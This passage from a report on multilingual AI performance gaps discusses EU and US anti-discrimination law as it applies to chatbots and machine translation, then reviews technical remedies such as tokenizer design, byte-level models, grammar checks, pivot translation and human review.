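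The court must then choose whom to compare. Suppose 40% of the office's users of Turkish origin write in Turkish and the other 60% write in German. As a group, they get correct answers 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 95% = 89% of the time, compared with 95% for everyone else. The gap between the ethnic groups is therefore 6 points, although the gap between the languages is 15. The claimant would prefer to compare users of the Turkish version with users of the German one, and the court's choice could decide the case.

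In *CHEZ* (2015), a case about a company that had placed electricity meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district, the Court of Justice held that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious or obvious. The disadvantage must still be real, and a gap between 16 and 19 correct answers out of 20 would prove little because it could be due to chance. If the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the office.

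The test compares Turkish speakers with the office's other users, so the office would not meet it by showing that Turkish speakers are better off with this chatbot than with none. This gives the office an awkward incentive to remove the Turkish version, which would end the gap. A German-only service would be easier to defend, because German is the language of the administration.

The office needs a legitimate aim to justify the gap, and answering more residents quickly is one. Saving money is not enough on its own, as the Court of Justice has held in sex discrimination cases. The office must also show that no alternative would have worked about as well while doing less harm. Suppose residents ask 2,000 questions a year in Turkish and get 400 wrong answers. If staff wrote and checked Turkish answers to the most common questions, which made up 60% of the total, about 160 wrong answers would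 remain. An office that had the audit results and ignored such an inexpensive improvement would probably lose the case, but it would probably win if the only remedy were to train a new model.

### Language in the EU Charter and the AI Act

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights lists language among the prohibited grounds of discrimination, along with ethnic origin. In 2012, the Court of Justice annulled notices for EU recruitment competitions that had appeared in full only in English, French and German.

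However, the Charter binds only the EU's own institutions and member states that are implementing EU law. It usually covers an asylum authority, because EU law governs the asylum procedure, but not a city that pays benefits under purely national law. The Race Equality Directive does not cover the conditions of entry and residence for people from outside the EU, so an asylum seeker harmed by a translation error would have a better argument under the Charter.

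A claimant against a private company normally has to rely on ethnic origin, because none of the EU's equality directives lists language as a protected ground. National law can go further. Berlin's anti-discrimination act, which applies to the city's public bodies, includes language as a separate ground.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does not require equal performance in all languages. It sets bias and accuracy rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that public authorities use to assess who is entitled to a benefit. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to use data that sufficiently represent the people the system is for. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the system's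 performance for specific groups where appropriate. A provider that published only the average of its German and Turkish scores might not satisfy Article 13.

These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), postponed the rules for sensitive uses such as benefits and asylum to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Other high-risk systems have until 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

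The chatbot in the example may never fall under them, because it explains the rules and does not assess anyone's entitlement. Its provider mainly has to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments did not defer it, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

An auditor who knows only which language people used cannot calculate the 6-point gap in the example. One amendment in the Omnibus could help auditors compare ethnic groups. According to Orrick, it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

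### Language and national origin in the United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits organisations that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color or national origin. Like the EU directive, it does not list language, so a claimant has to connect language to national origin. One way is to show that an organisation used language as a proxy, for example by turning away Spanish speakers to exclude Mexicans. The other was to show disparate impact. According to the National Law Review, the Justice Department used to hold that failing to provide language assistance had a disparate impact based on national origin.

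The Supreme Court has dealt with language under Title VI twice. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), it ruled for Chinese-speaking pupils in San Francisco whose schools taught them only in English. *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) concerned Alabama's English-only driving test. The Court held that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to the federal agencies.

Federal agencies have now largely withdrawn their guidance on access for people with limited English. On 1 March 2025, President Trump made English the official language by Executive Order 14224. The same order revoked Executive Order 13166, in which President Clinton had directed agencies in 2000 to improve access for people with limited English (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources*, 2025). The Justice Department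 then withdrew its guidance to funding recipients, effective 21 March 2025 (Department of Justice, *Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients*, 2025). Homeland Security withdrew its own on 14 July 2026 (AILA, *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance*, 2026).

The Attorney General suspended LEP.gov, the government's website on language access, in a July 2025 memo, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Department of Justice, 2025). According to the National Law Review, the memo distinguishes language from national origin and describes cases where language is a proxy for national origin as "rare". Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to 'Non-Essential Language Services'* reports that the memo urges agencies to cut non-essential language services and supports the use of AI translation. If agencies follow both recommendations, more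 people will depend on machine translation while having fewer legal means to challenge its quality.

The most important change came on 10 December 2025, when the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. The deleted text had prohibited methods of administration that have the effect of discriminating by race, color or national origin. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed on 11 June 2026 and the Labor Department on 2 July, according to National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services announced its version on 23 July, and the Department of Education (2026) made the change on 24 July.

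Losing these provisions may matter less in practice than in law, because the Department of Justice describes its enforcement of them since 2001 as minimal and sporadic. The Fair Housing Act still recognises disparate impact, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

Opponents of the 2025 changes argue that much of the old law remains in place. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, says in *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* that the executive order and the July memo bind only federal agencies and do not change the duties of state health departments and other recipients. That reading of the two documents is reasonable, but the later regulations do apply to recipients. Three members of Congress, Chu, Meng and Vargas (2025), also accuse the Attorney General of misrepresenting *Lau*.

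If the benefits office in the example were American and received federal money, a claimant would now have to prove intent. The agencies still accept statistics as evidence of intent, but a 15-point gap would hardly be enough by itself. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that officials discriminate intentionally only if they act because of the harm to a group, not in spite of it. An office that kept a poor Turkish chatbot to save money would therefore probably not violate Title VI, but an office whose emails showed that it kept the chatbot to discourage Turkish applicants would.

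A model case in *Enforcement Guidance* (Gibbs, 2025), a memo for staff at the federal housing department, shows how far the standard has moved. In this real complaint, a Korean speaker who had applied for a housing voucher said that a housing authority had not translated all vital documents and had used machine translation without human review. Gibbs concludes that there was no reasonable cause to find discrimination. The authority had offered her an interpreter, which she declined in writing, and later gave her a new voucher.

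Gibbs adds that she would also have lost under the older "meaningful access" test. The factors in that test are how many people with limited English the programme serves, how often they use it, how important it is, and what resources and costs are involved. Koreans made up less than 5% of the city's population, which counted against her. The test so gives the least protection to speakers of small languages, for whom machine translation is often worst. Gibbs does not discuss whether the translations were accurate. By his account, a staff member first explained the loss of the voucher to her in Korean in October 2023, 13 months after it expired.

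### The health rule on human review

American health care has a more specific rule, which does not depend on proving intent or a performance gap. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, gives the text as of 20 July 2026. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

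- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions would normally meet at least one of these conditions. The rule applies equally to all languages, so a hospital must have both Spanish and Somali translations reviewed, although the Seattle study found far more serious errors in Somali.

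The rule still applies after two recent legal changes. In October 2025, a federal court struck down other parts of the Section 1557 regulations, but HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the remaining provisions are in force. LeadingAge notes that the July 2026 change to disparate impact applies only to Title VI.

It is less clear how the rule applies to chatbots. The regulations define machine translation as automated translation between languages. If a chatbot writes its answer directly in Somali, a translator has no English source text to compare it with. The hospital must still provide accurate and timely language assistance, but nobody has to check each answer before the patient reads it. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* calls the federal framework "ambiguous" and notes that states add their own disclosure and review requirements.

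### Bias without intent

The law's focus on intent and protected grounds leaves out the broader moral claim that developers can unintentionally build a preference for some languages into a system. Bella, Helm and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity*, call this language modelling bias. They define a system as biased in this way if it performs distinctly better in one supported language than in another on equivalent input, and they measure the bias by the coefficient of variation of the scores.

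They concede that this definition "will find bias everywhere" if applied without conditions, because no system works equally well in any two languages. They focus mainly on structural bias, which more data cannot remove. One of their examples is a multilingual dictionary that links words through English meanings. Swahili and Japanese both have separate words for cooked and uncooked rice, but the dictionary links all of them to the English *rice* and loses the distinction. Adding more Swahili words would not help, because the dictionary has nowhere to record it.

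Some translation systems translate between two other languages by going through English. The French *cousine* means a female cousin, and Italian has a matching word, *cugina*. But a system that translates into English first gets *cousin*, which does not specify gender, and may then produce the masculine *cugino* in Italian. This error comes entirely from the choice to go through English.

Bella and colleagues also blame research methods. Developers who do not know a language may delete its accents as "special characters" or train on pages in the wrong language without noticing. They argue that developers are responsible for these mistakes, even without ill will, because they could have worked with speakers of the language. Bias matters most, in their view, when it affects groups already vulnerable or marginalised.

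Their evidence for structural bias in current language models is weaker. They calculate a bias of 0.22 for the older model mT5 and 0.05 for PaLM-2 on question answering in 12 languages, including Finnish, Slovak and Swahili. But they acknowledge that these figures largely reflect training data. Isolating the effect of design would require an equal amount of data for each language, and the experiments on tokenizers and inflection have not isolated it either.

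### The objection from data and cost

The main objection is that unequal data and costs are facts about the world, not discrimination. Developers did not decide how much Quechua text exists. If an improvement costs €700,000 per language, it costs less than 2 cents for each of about 40 million Polish speakers and €100 for each of the 7,000 speakers of Lower Sorbian, so a developer who improves Polish first is not showing contempt for Sorbs.

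The Department of Justice makes a more general version of this argument against disparate impact. It holds that the law guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes, and that an organisation may not know about a disparity until it pays for an investigation. It also argues that liability for unintended disparities pushes organisations to sort people by race or origin, which the Constitution restricts.

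Bella and colleagues can answer that the amount of data partly results from choices. Swahili has about 80 million speakers and Breton about 200,000, but in early 2023 each had between 76,000 and 79,000 Wikipedia articles, so the number of potential users does not explain the amount of text. Developers also decide which languages to support. In the translation tests by Hirak and colleagues, official support for a language predicted the quality of Tower+'s translations far better than grammar did.

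This is a good argument that society treats languages unequally, but it does not show that a particular benefits office did anything wrong. The office did not write the Breton articles or neglect the Swahili ones. Supporters of the objection can reasonably say that public funding for language data is a better response than lawsuits against whoever uses the model.

They can also point out that a duty of equal performance may hurt the people it is meant to protect. The measure of language modelling bias counts only the languages that a system supports. System A in the earlier example, with scores of 90, 80, 75 and 55, has a bias of 0.20. If the provider drops the fourth language, the bias falls to 0.09, even though speakers of that language can no longer use the system in it.

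The reply to the argument about opportunity is stronger. A resident who gets the wrong deadline from a public chatbot loses the opportunity to apply, not just an equal outcome. The EU test also considers data and cost, at the justification stage, where the office has to show what an improvement would have required. The Department of Justice considered keeping a limited form of disparate impact and rejected it, while accepting that repeal might "leave some problems unaddressed and others inadequately addressed". An unintended, avoidable gap that would cost little to fix is one of those problems. The office would have to explain in the EU why it did not fix the gap, but it no longer has to under Title VI.

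## What reduces the gap

Developers can reduce the gap at any stage where errors arise, from the text a user types to the service around the model. Most remedies help some users but make the service less accurate, more expensive or slower for others. Some users may also see no benefit. For example, training a model to handle unusual English endings helps people who write learner's English but not those who write correct Turkish.

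### Training on altered endings

After their MORPHEUS tests, Tan and colleagues proposed a remedy called adversarial fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples with altered word endings. Because running the MORPHEUS search on every training example would have taken too long, they chose endings at random, in proportion to how often each type, such as plural nouns or *-ing* forms, occurred in the altered test sentences that had lowered a score. They made four altered copies of each training example this way, then trained the model for one more epoch (one pass through the data) on the originals and copies together.

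Base-Inflection Encoding changes the input instead. In *Mind Your Inflections!* (2020), Tan, Joty and colleagues replaced each inflected noun, verb and adjective with its dictionary form and a symbol for its inflection, so *took* became *take* plus a past-tense symbol. An ordinary tokenizer then processed the result. If a learner writes "schedule to returned" instead of "scheduled to return", the model still receives *schedule* and *return*, and only the symbols differ.

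The table gives results for both methods from 2020. The question answering scores are F1 on answerable questions, and the translation scores are BLEU. For the fine-tuned systems, the last column shows the result of a new search aimed at the retrained model.

| Remedy and task | Standard text, before | Standard text, after | Altered text, before | Altered text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, question answering | 88.5 | 86.8 | 69.5 | 82.8 |
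| Fine-tuning, English-French translation | 43.2 | 39.8 | 20.6 | 31.4 |
| Encoding, question answering | 74.6 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 71.3 |
| Encoding, English-German translation | 29.1 | 29.6 | 14.7 | 17.8 |

Fine-tuning reduced the drop in question answering scores from 19 points to 4, but it gave people who write standard English slightly worse answers and noticeably worse translations. With Base-Inflection Encoding, their results were almost as good as before. After an extra epoch of training on the same question answering model, the two methods did about equally well on altered questions (72.2 for fine-tuning and 72.6 for the encoding), but fine-tuning did better on standard ones (79.1 against 75.5).

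The fine-tuning results may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the proportions of endings came from the sentences later used for testing. Tan and colleagues also compare the method to curing a symptom, since developers have to repeat it for every new set of training data. They considered running a grammar correction program before the main model, but this would double the computing needed for each request, and they expected institutions with little money to leave it out.

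Neither method transfers safely to Polish or Russian. In English, a model can pay less attention to endings because word order shows who did what. A Polish model trained to ignore changes in word endings might no longer distinguish "the doctor called the nurse" from "the nurse called the doctor". Base-Inflection Encoding at least keeps the endings as symbols, but it needs software that can analyze every word, and some words are ambiguous, such as the Turkish *çocukları*, which has four readings.

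### Parity-aware byte-pair encoding

Ordinary byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pair of tokens in the whole training text, so pairs from English usually win. Foroutan and colleagues changed only this choice. Before each merge, parity-aware byte-pair encoding splits a small set of sentences that exist in every language and calculates each language's compression rate:

CR(*ℓ*) = number of sentences / number of tokens they need in language *ℓ*

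It picks the language with the lowest rate, merges the most frequent pair in that language's training text, and applies the merge to all languages. Then it measures the rates again. The invented figures below show one step.

| Language | Tokens for the same 100 sentences | Most frequent pair | Occurrences in training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | t + h | 80,000 |
| Polish | 9,600 | i + e | 12,000 |
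| Finnish | 9,700 | e + n | 5,000 |

Because Finnish needs the most tokens, the parity-aware method merges *e* and *n* instead of *t* and *h*, which the ordinary method would merge. English benefits a little too, in words like *then*. If Finnish needs 9,500 tokens after this merge and Polish needs 9,580, the next merge comes from Polish.

Foroutan and colleagues' tokenizer lowered the Gini coefficient of token counts across 30 languages from 0.064 to 0.007, with hardly any change in total compression. It uses the same procedure as an ordinary tokenizer to split text, so it adds no computation when people use the model, but developers need some parallel sentences to guide the merges. The researchers measured equality on other sentences from the same collection, so token counts may be less equal on other kinds of text.

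To check accuracy, they trained 3-billion-parameter models and tested them on 12 benchmarks in 22 languages. The models used hybrid versions of the method, which make the first half of their merges the ordinary way. With the basic hybrid, accuracy rose in 14 languages, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 2, and most differences were within the margin of error. Accuracy rose from 29.8% to 31.1% in Polish and fell from 39.0% to 38.5% in Turkish.

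This is weak evidence that the method does no harm. Guessing would score 35% in Turkish, and a small loss would not show up in models that do little better than guessing. The hybrids' token counts are also less equal than those of the version that reached 0.007.

### Tokenizers that follow morphemes

A morphology-aware tokenizer uses stems and endings to decide where to split words. Raja's VerChol first looks for the whole Tamil word in its vocabulary. If the word is missing, VerChol tries to split it using a list of 11,974 roots and 266 suffixes. If that fails, it falls back on syllables and single characters. VerChol averaged 1.86 tokens per word, compared with 2.85 for byte-pair encoding. This comparison counted each of 483,313 distinct words once, so rare words mattered as much as common ones. Raja measured only token counts and did not train a language model to see whether answers improved.

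*QuechuaTok* (Contreras, 2026) tests a tokenizer that uses a handmade list of 23 Quechua suffixes. In a test of 15 words, it found 83.33% of the morpheme boundaries, while byte-pair encoding found 6.67%. These percentages would fit 25 and 2 boundaries out of 30. The difference is large, but 15 words cannot represent Quechua, and the test does not penalise extra cuts.

Her translation experiment is more informative. Two small models learned to translate from Spanish into Quechua from 91,000 sentence pairs. Both translated poorly, but the one with the suffix-based tokenizer scored higher on 12,206 test pairs than the one with byte-pair encoding, with a BLEU of 7.05 against 4.18 and a chrF of 41.10 against 35.13. Some of the gain may come from its larger vocabulary, which had 22,000 entries against 16,000. The better translations also took 63% more tokens, so a user who pays by the token would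 pay more for them.

Comparisons across many languages are less favourable to tokenizers that follow morpheme boundaries. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) tested whether existing models did better on seven tasks when their tokenizers followed these boundaries more closely. Alignment explained 2.4% of the variance in performance when measured by the share of true boundaries found, and 0.5% when measured by the share of cuts that were correct. Closer alignment was associated with slightly worse performance.

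Part of the negative relationship may come from how alignment is measured. A tokenizer that splits words into many small pieces will match many true boundaries by chance, and tokenizers tend to split words this way in languages they cover poorly. The study also compares different languages, whereas Contreras changed the tokenizer for one language. Better alignment could help Quechua even if it does not explain why models do better in Spanish than in Finnish.

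The choice of tokenization algorithm may matter more than how well tokens align with morphemes. *Unigram*, an alternative to byte-pair encoding, starts with an oversized vocabulary and removes the least useful entries. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025), which measured alignment on Telugu words, reports that plain Unigram tokenizers did best in most settings. Better alignment correlated with moderately better results on grammatical tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, and adding morphological splits improved byte-pair encoding. A developer with no morphological software for a language could try Unigram first.

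### Byte-level models

Byte-level models such as ByT5 read raw bytes instead of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they can process any script and have no unknown words. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026) cites earlier research in which such models translated rare and morphologically complex words better than models with ordinary tokens. Wan's translation experiments found no significant differences between six languages when the text was represented as bytes.

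Byte-level models process longer sequences, which makes them slower and more expensive to run, as *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) points out. The Turkish word *evlerimizden* ("from our houses"), for example, is 12 bytes but can be as few as four subword tokens. Byte-level models also do not make costs equal across languages, because some languages still need more bytes than others to express the same content (the byte premium).

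Newer designs shorten the byte sequences. MYTE gives short byte codes to morpheme-like pieces found automatically in each language. The Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into patches, with more patches where the next byte is hard to predict. *H-Net++* (2025) describes a network that learns to group bytes itself and is meant for languages such as Persian, Turkish and Finnish.

*Equity with Efficiency* compares MYTE and the Byte Latent Transformer with the two kinds of byte-pair encoding by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method on the same text in English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia.

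| Method | Gini coefficient of token counts | Average token premium | Training time (hours) | BLEU from English | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary byte-pair encoding | 0.220 | 1.73 | 68 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Parity-aware byte-pair encoding | 0.028 | 1.24 | 87 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| MYTE | 0.086 | 1.23 | 300 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| Byte Latent Transformer | 0.212 | 2.87 | 160 | 10.8 | 11.7 |

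MYTE translated best but took more than four times as long to train as ordinary byte-pair encoding. The extra computation probably doesn't explain its lead, since the conclusions were the same when models were trained on equal numbers of tokens. The paper attributes the lead to MYTE's better handling of complex word forms, but that can only be part of the explanation, because five of the ten languages (Chinese, Khmer, Lao, Thai and Vietnamese) have almost no inflection. MYTE also did no better than chance at choosing the right ending for a story.

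### Whether equal token counts bring equal quality

Parity-aware byte-pair encoding made token counts far more equal in the Southeast Asian test, but its translations from English scored 2 BLEU points lower than the ordinary method's. Some of the equality came from using more tokens for well-served languages, since the same training text took 82 billion tokens instead of 72 billion.

In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. Their main comparison varied only the tokenizer and measured how many bits each model needed to predict a byte of text in 31 languages. Prediction got worse in every language when that language was left out of the tokenizer's training text. The choice of tokenizer generally mattered most for languages with little text.

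Yet prediction in those languages also got worse when their share of the tokenizer's training text matched or exceeded that of the others, possibly because adding vocabulary entries without adding text leaves fewer examples of each entry. The effect was stronger when the model saw the same text repeatedly. A developer who adds Quechua tokens should therefore also add Quechua text to the model's training data.

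No tokenizer was best in every language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one. But Meister and colleagues used nine measurements, taken separately for each language, to predict which of two tokenizers would do better on average, and they were right in 89% of cases. This lets a developer discard bad tokenizers before paying to train a model. A token count alone is not enough for that, and *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) makes the same point about any single feature.

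Changing the tokenizer can bring large gains. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a small Spanish model scored 56.6% on a sentence completion test with a tokenizer made for Spanish, up from 52.7% with Llama's tokenizer. The English score was 57.7%, so the change closed almost four-fifths of the gap. On elementary science questions, it closed only about a sixth of the gap, from 14.3 points to 11.8. A larger model with the Spanish tokenizer was still 4.4 points behind English in sentence completion. These results are for Spanish, which uses Latin letters and has plenty of text available, conditions that make a good tokenizer easiest to build.

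Equal token counts are worthwhile in themselves because they make price, delay and context space more equal. Arnett and colleagues reduced token premiums significantly by choosing a different vocabulary size for each language's own tokenizer. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokenizer whose tokens can span several words. It reduces token counts for English too, so English speakers need not be worse off. The paper makes no claim about answer quality. A provider could also equalise prices without a new tokenizer by charging less per token in languages that need more tokens, but replies in those languages would still be slower.

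### More text and further training

Adding training text addresses the best-supported cause of the gap. Further training greatly improved Sorbian translation and the production of Greek word forms. But the Sorbian model trained only on translation got worse at answering questions, so the added material has to include the task users need.

The effect of training on more text depends on the model and the task. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, collected 71,567 documents in Bashkir, an agglutinative language of Russia, and further trained three models on 10,000 of them. Perplexity fell by 0.58 for Phi-3-mini and 0.33 for YandexGPT, but rose by 1.15 for Mistral. Yet Mistral improved the most at sorting texts into two categories, gaining 4 points. Developers therefore have to measure the effect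 on the task itself.

Choosing a better base model can require fewer resources than collecting more text. YandexGPT had already been trained on Russian, which uses the Cyrillic script as Bashkir does, and it split Bashkir words into fewer tokens than Mistral did. Native speakers rated its Bashkir writing 3.28 and Mistral's 2.52, though they judged only 11 texts from the model.

The *HealMed* tests showed that recent commercial models have small gaps even in some languages with little text. More training text probably contributed, but these models also differ from weaker ones in size and training methods, and their developers rarely publish enough to separate the effects.

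### Grammar checks during generation

A system can also check word forms as it writes. It can do this with a finite-state automaton, a network of states in which every path from start to finish spells a valid word. After Turkish *evler* "houses", the automaton has a path for *-den* "from" but none for *-dan*, because the vowel of the ending has to match the stem. A translation system can use the automaton to discard any token that would lead to an impossible word.

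In 2025, Isangulov and colleagues combined a language model with such an automaton for Bashkir, using grammar rules extracted automatically from text. Arabov and Khaybullina report that BLEU rose from 16.14 to 25.71 and chrF from 45.13 to 50.87 without retraining the translator. The larger relative gain in BLEU (59%, compared with 13% for chrF) would be expected if the automaton mainly corrected word endings, because chrF already gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending. This is one result for one language, and the scores do not show how many serious errors remained.

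The check's accuracy depends on its rules. A later version of the Bashkir system recognised 174 of 250 test forms, so a strict filter would have blocked the other 76. A trained developer with a description of a related language can write the rules by hand in as little as two weeks, according to *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020), but it can take much longer.

An automaton that checks whether words are well formed can accept a wrong translation. If a system writes Turkish *evlerimize* "to our houses" where the source has "from our houses", the automaton accepts the word because it is correctly formed. It would also accept every word of a Polish translation in which the nurse calls the doctor when the source has the doctor calling the nurse. Grammar checks like this make text more readable, but readers may trust a wrong translation more once its obvious mistakes are gone.

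### Translating the question into English first

A service can translate a question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back. This uses the model's best language, but either translation can introduce an error. Suppose each translation preserves the meaning 95% of the time, the model answers 90% of English questions correctly, and errors are independent. The user then gets a correct answer about 81% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95). That is a gain of about 31 percentage points for a language in which the model answers 50% of questions correctly, but only about 1 point if it already answers 80% correctly.

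Translation is often worst in the languages that most need answers routed through English. Google Translate did so badly on emergency instructions in Armenian in 2021 that it would often have changed the meaning of even a perfect English answer. Both translation and direct answers have improved since. For a model like GPT-5.4, whose medical answers were no worse in languages with less data, going through English could do more harm than good.

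Translating into English also loses information that word endings carry. When a Polish woman writes *zemdlałam* "I fainted", the ending shows that she is a woman. The English translation drops this, so the model may not consider pregnancy as a cause. The translated reply may also address her as a man, with *Czy był pan u lekarza?* "Have you seen a doctor, sir?" A service can reduce this loss by giving the model the original question along with the translation. Translating through English is more promising for the small models tested on health questions in Hausa, because they did far better in English, but a clinic without internet access would also need a good Hausa translation program that runs on its own computer.

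### Testing, warnings and human translators

Some failures are easy to find if someone checks for them. Bolgov (2026), in *Script Correction and Synthetic Pivoting*, found that a translation model from the Chinese company Tencent wrote Kazakh and Bashkir in Arabic script by default. Kazakh speakers in China use that script, but most readers in Kazakhstan and Bashkortostan would expect Cyrillic. A small amount of further training corrected the problem. A provider that tested only whether the model "supports Kazakh" could have launched a service whose output many users could not read.

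Each language needs its own test of at least a few hundred cases before launch, and native speakers should judge some of them. Arabov and Khaybullina found that language models' ratings of Bashkir text correlated only moderately with those of native speakers for grammar and coherence (0.33 to 0.46), and hardly at all for whether the language was correct (0.16). The provider should repeat the test when it changes the model, because an update that improves average performance can worsen performance in one language.

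If a service fails the test in a language, the provider can limit it to low-risk questions in that language or warn users. A general notice that "translations may contain errors" is less useful than a warning in the user's own language that identifies a specific risk, such as a wrong dose or deadline, and includes someone to ask. The warning also has to reach the person who relies on the output. When Facebook mistranslated the Palestinian worker's greeting, the Israeli police needed the warning, not the worker. Showing the original beside the translation also helps, because a relative or colleague who reads both languages can then check it.

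Human review prevents more harm but costs more. Suppose translators correct every text at the hospital in the earlier invented example, which gives instructions to 1,000 patients in each of two languages. Suppose also that they take 7.1 minutes per text, the average in the study by Brewster and colleagues, and remove 90% of the dangerous errors.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
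| Unnoticed dangerous errors before review | 10 | 135 |
| After review | 1 | about 14 |
| Translators' time | 118 hours | 118 hours |
| Time per unnoticed error prevented | 13 hours | about 1 hour |

A warning that doubled the share of patients who notice an error in the second language, from 10% to 20%, would still leave 120 errors unnoticed. If translators are scarce, the hospital should assign them to the second language first, though American rules require review of critical texts in both languages. Reviewers also need enough time, or they may let a poor draft through, as the Somali translators in that study seem to have done.

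Referral to a human translator works best when the service decides in advance which cases need one, because users often cannot tell that an answer is wrong. A benefits chatbot could refer every question about an appeal deadline in any language in which it failed testing. An interpreter could read the final text of an asylum statement back to the applicant before anyone submits it. A woman who had said "I" could then correct "we" before an official treated the difference as a contradiction.
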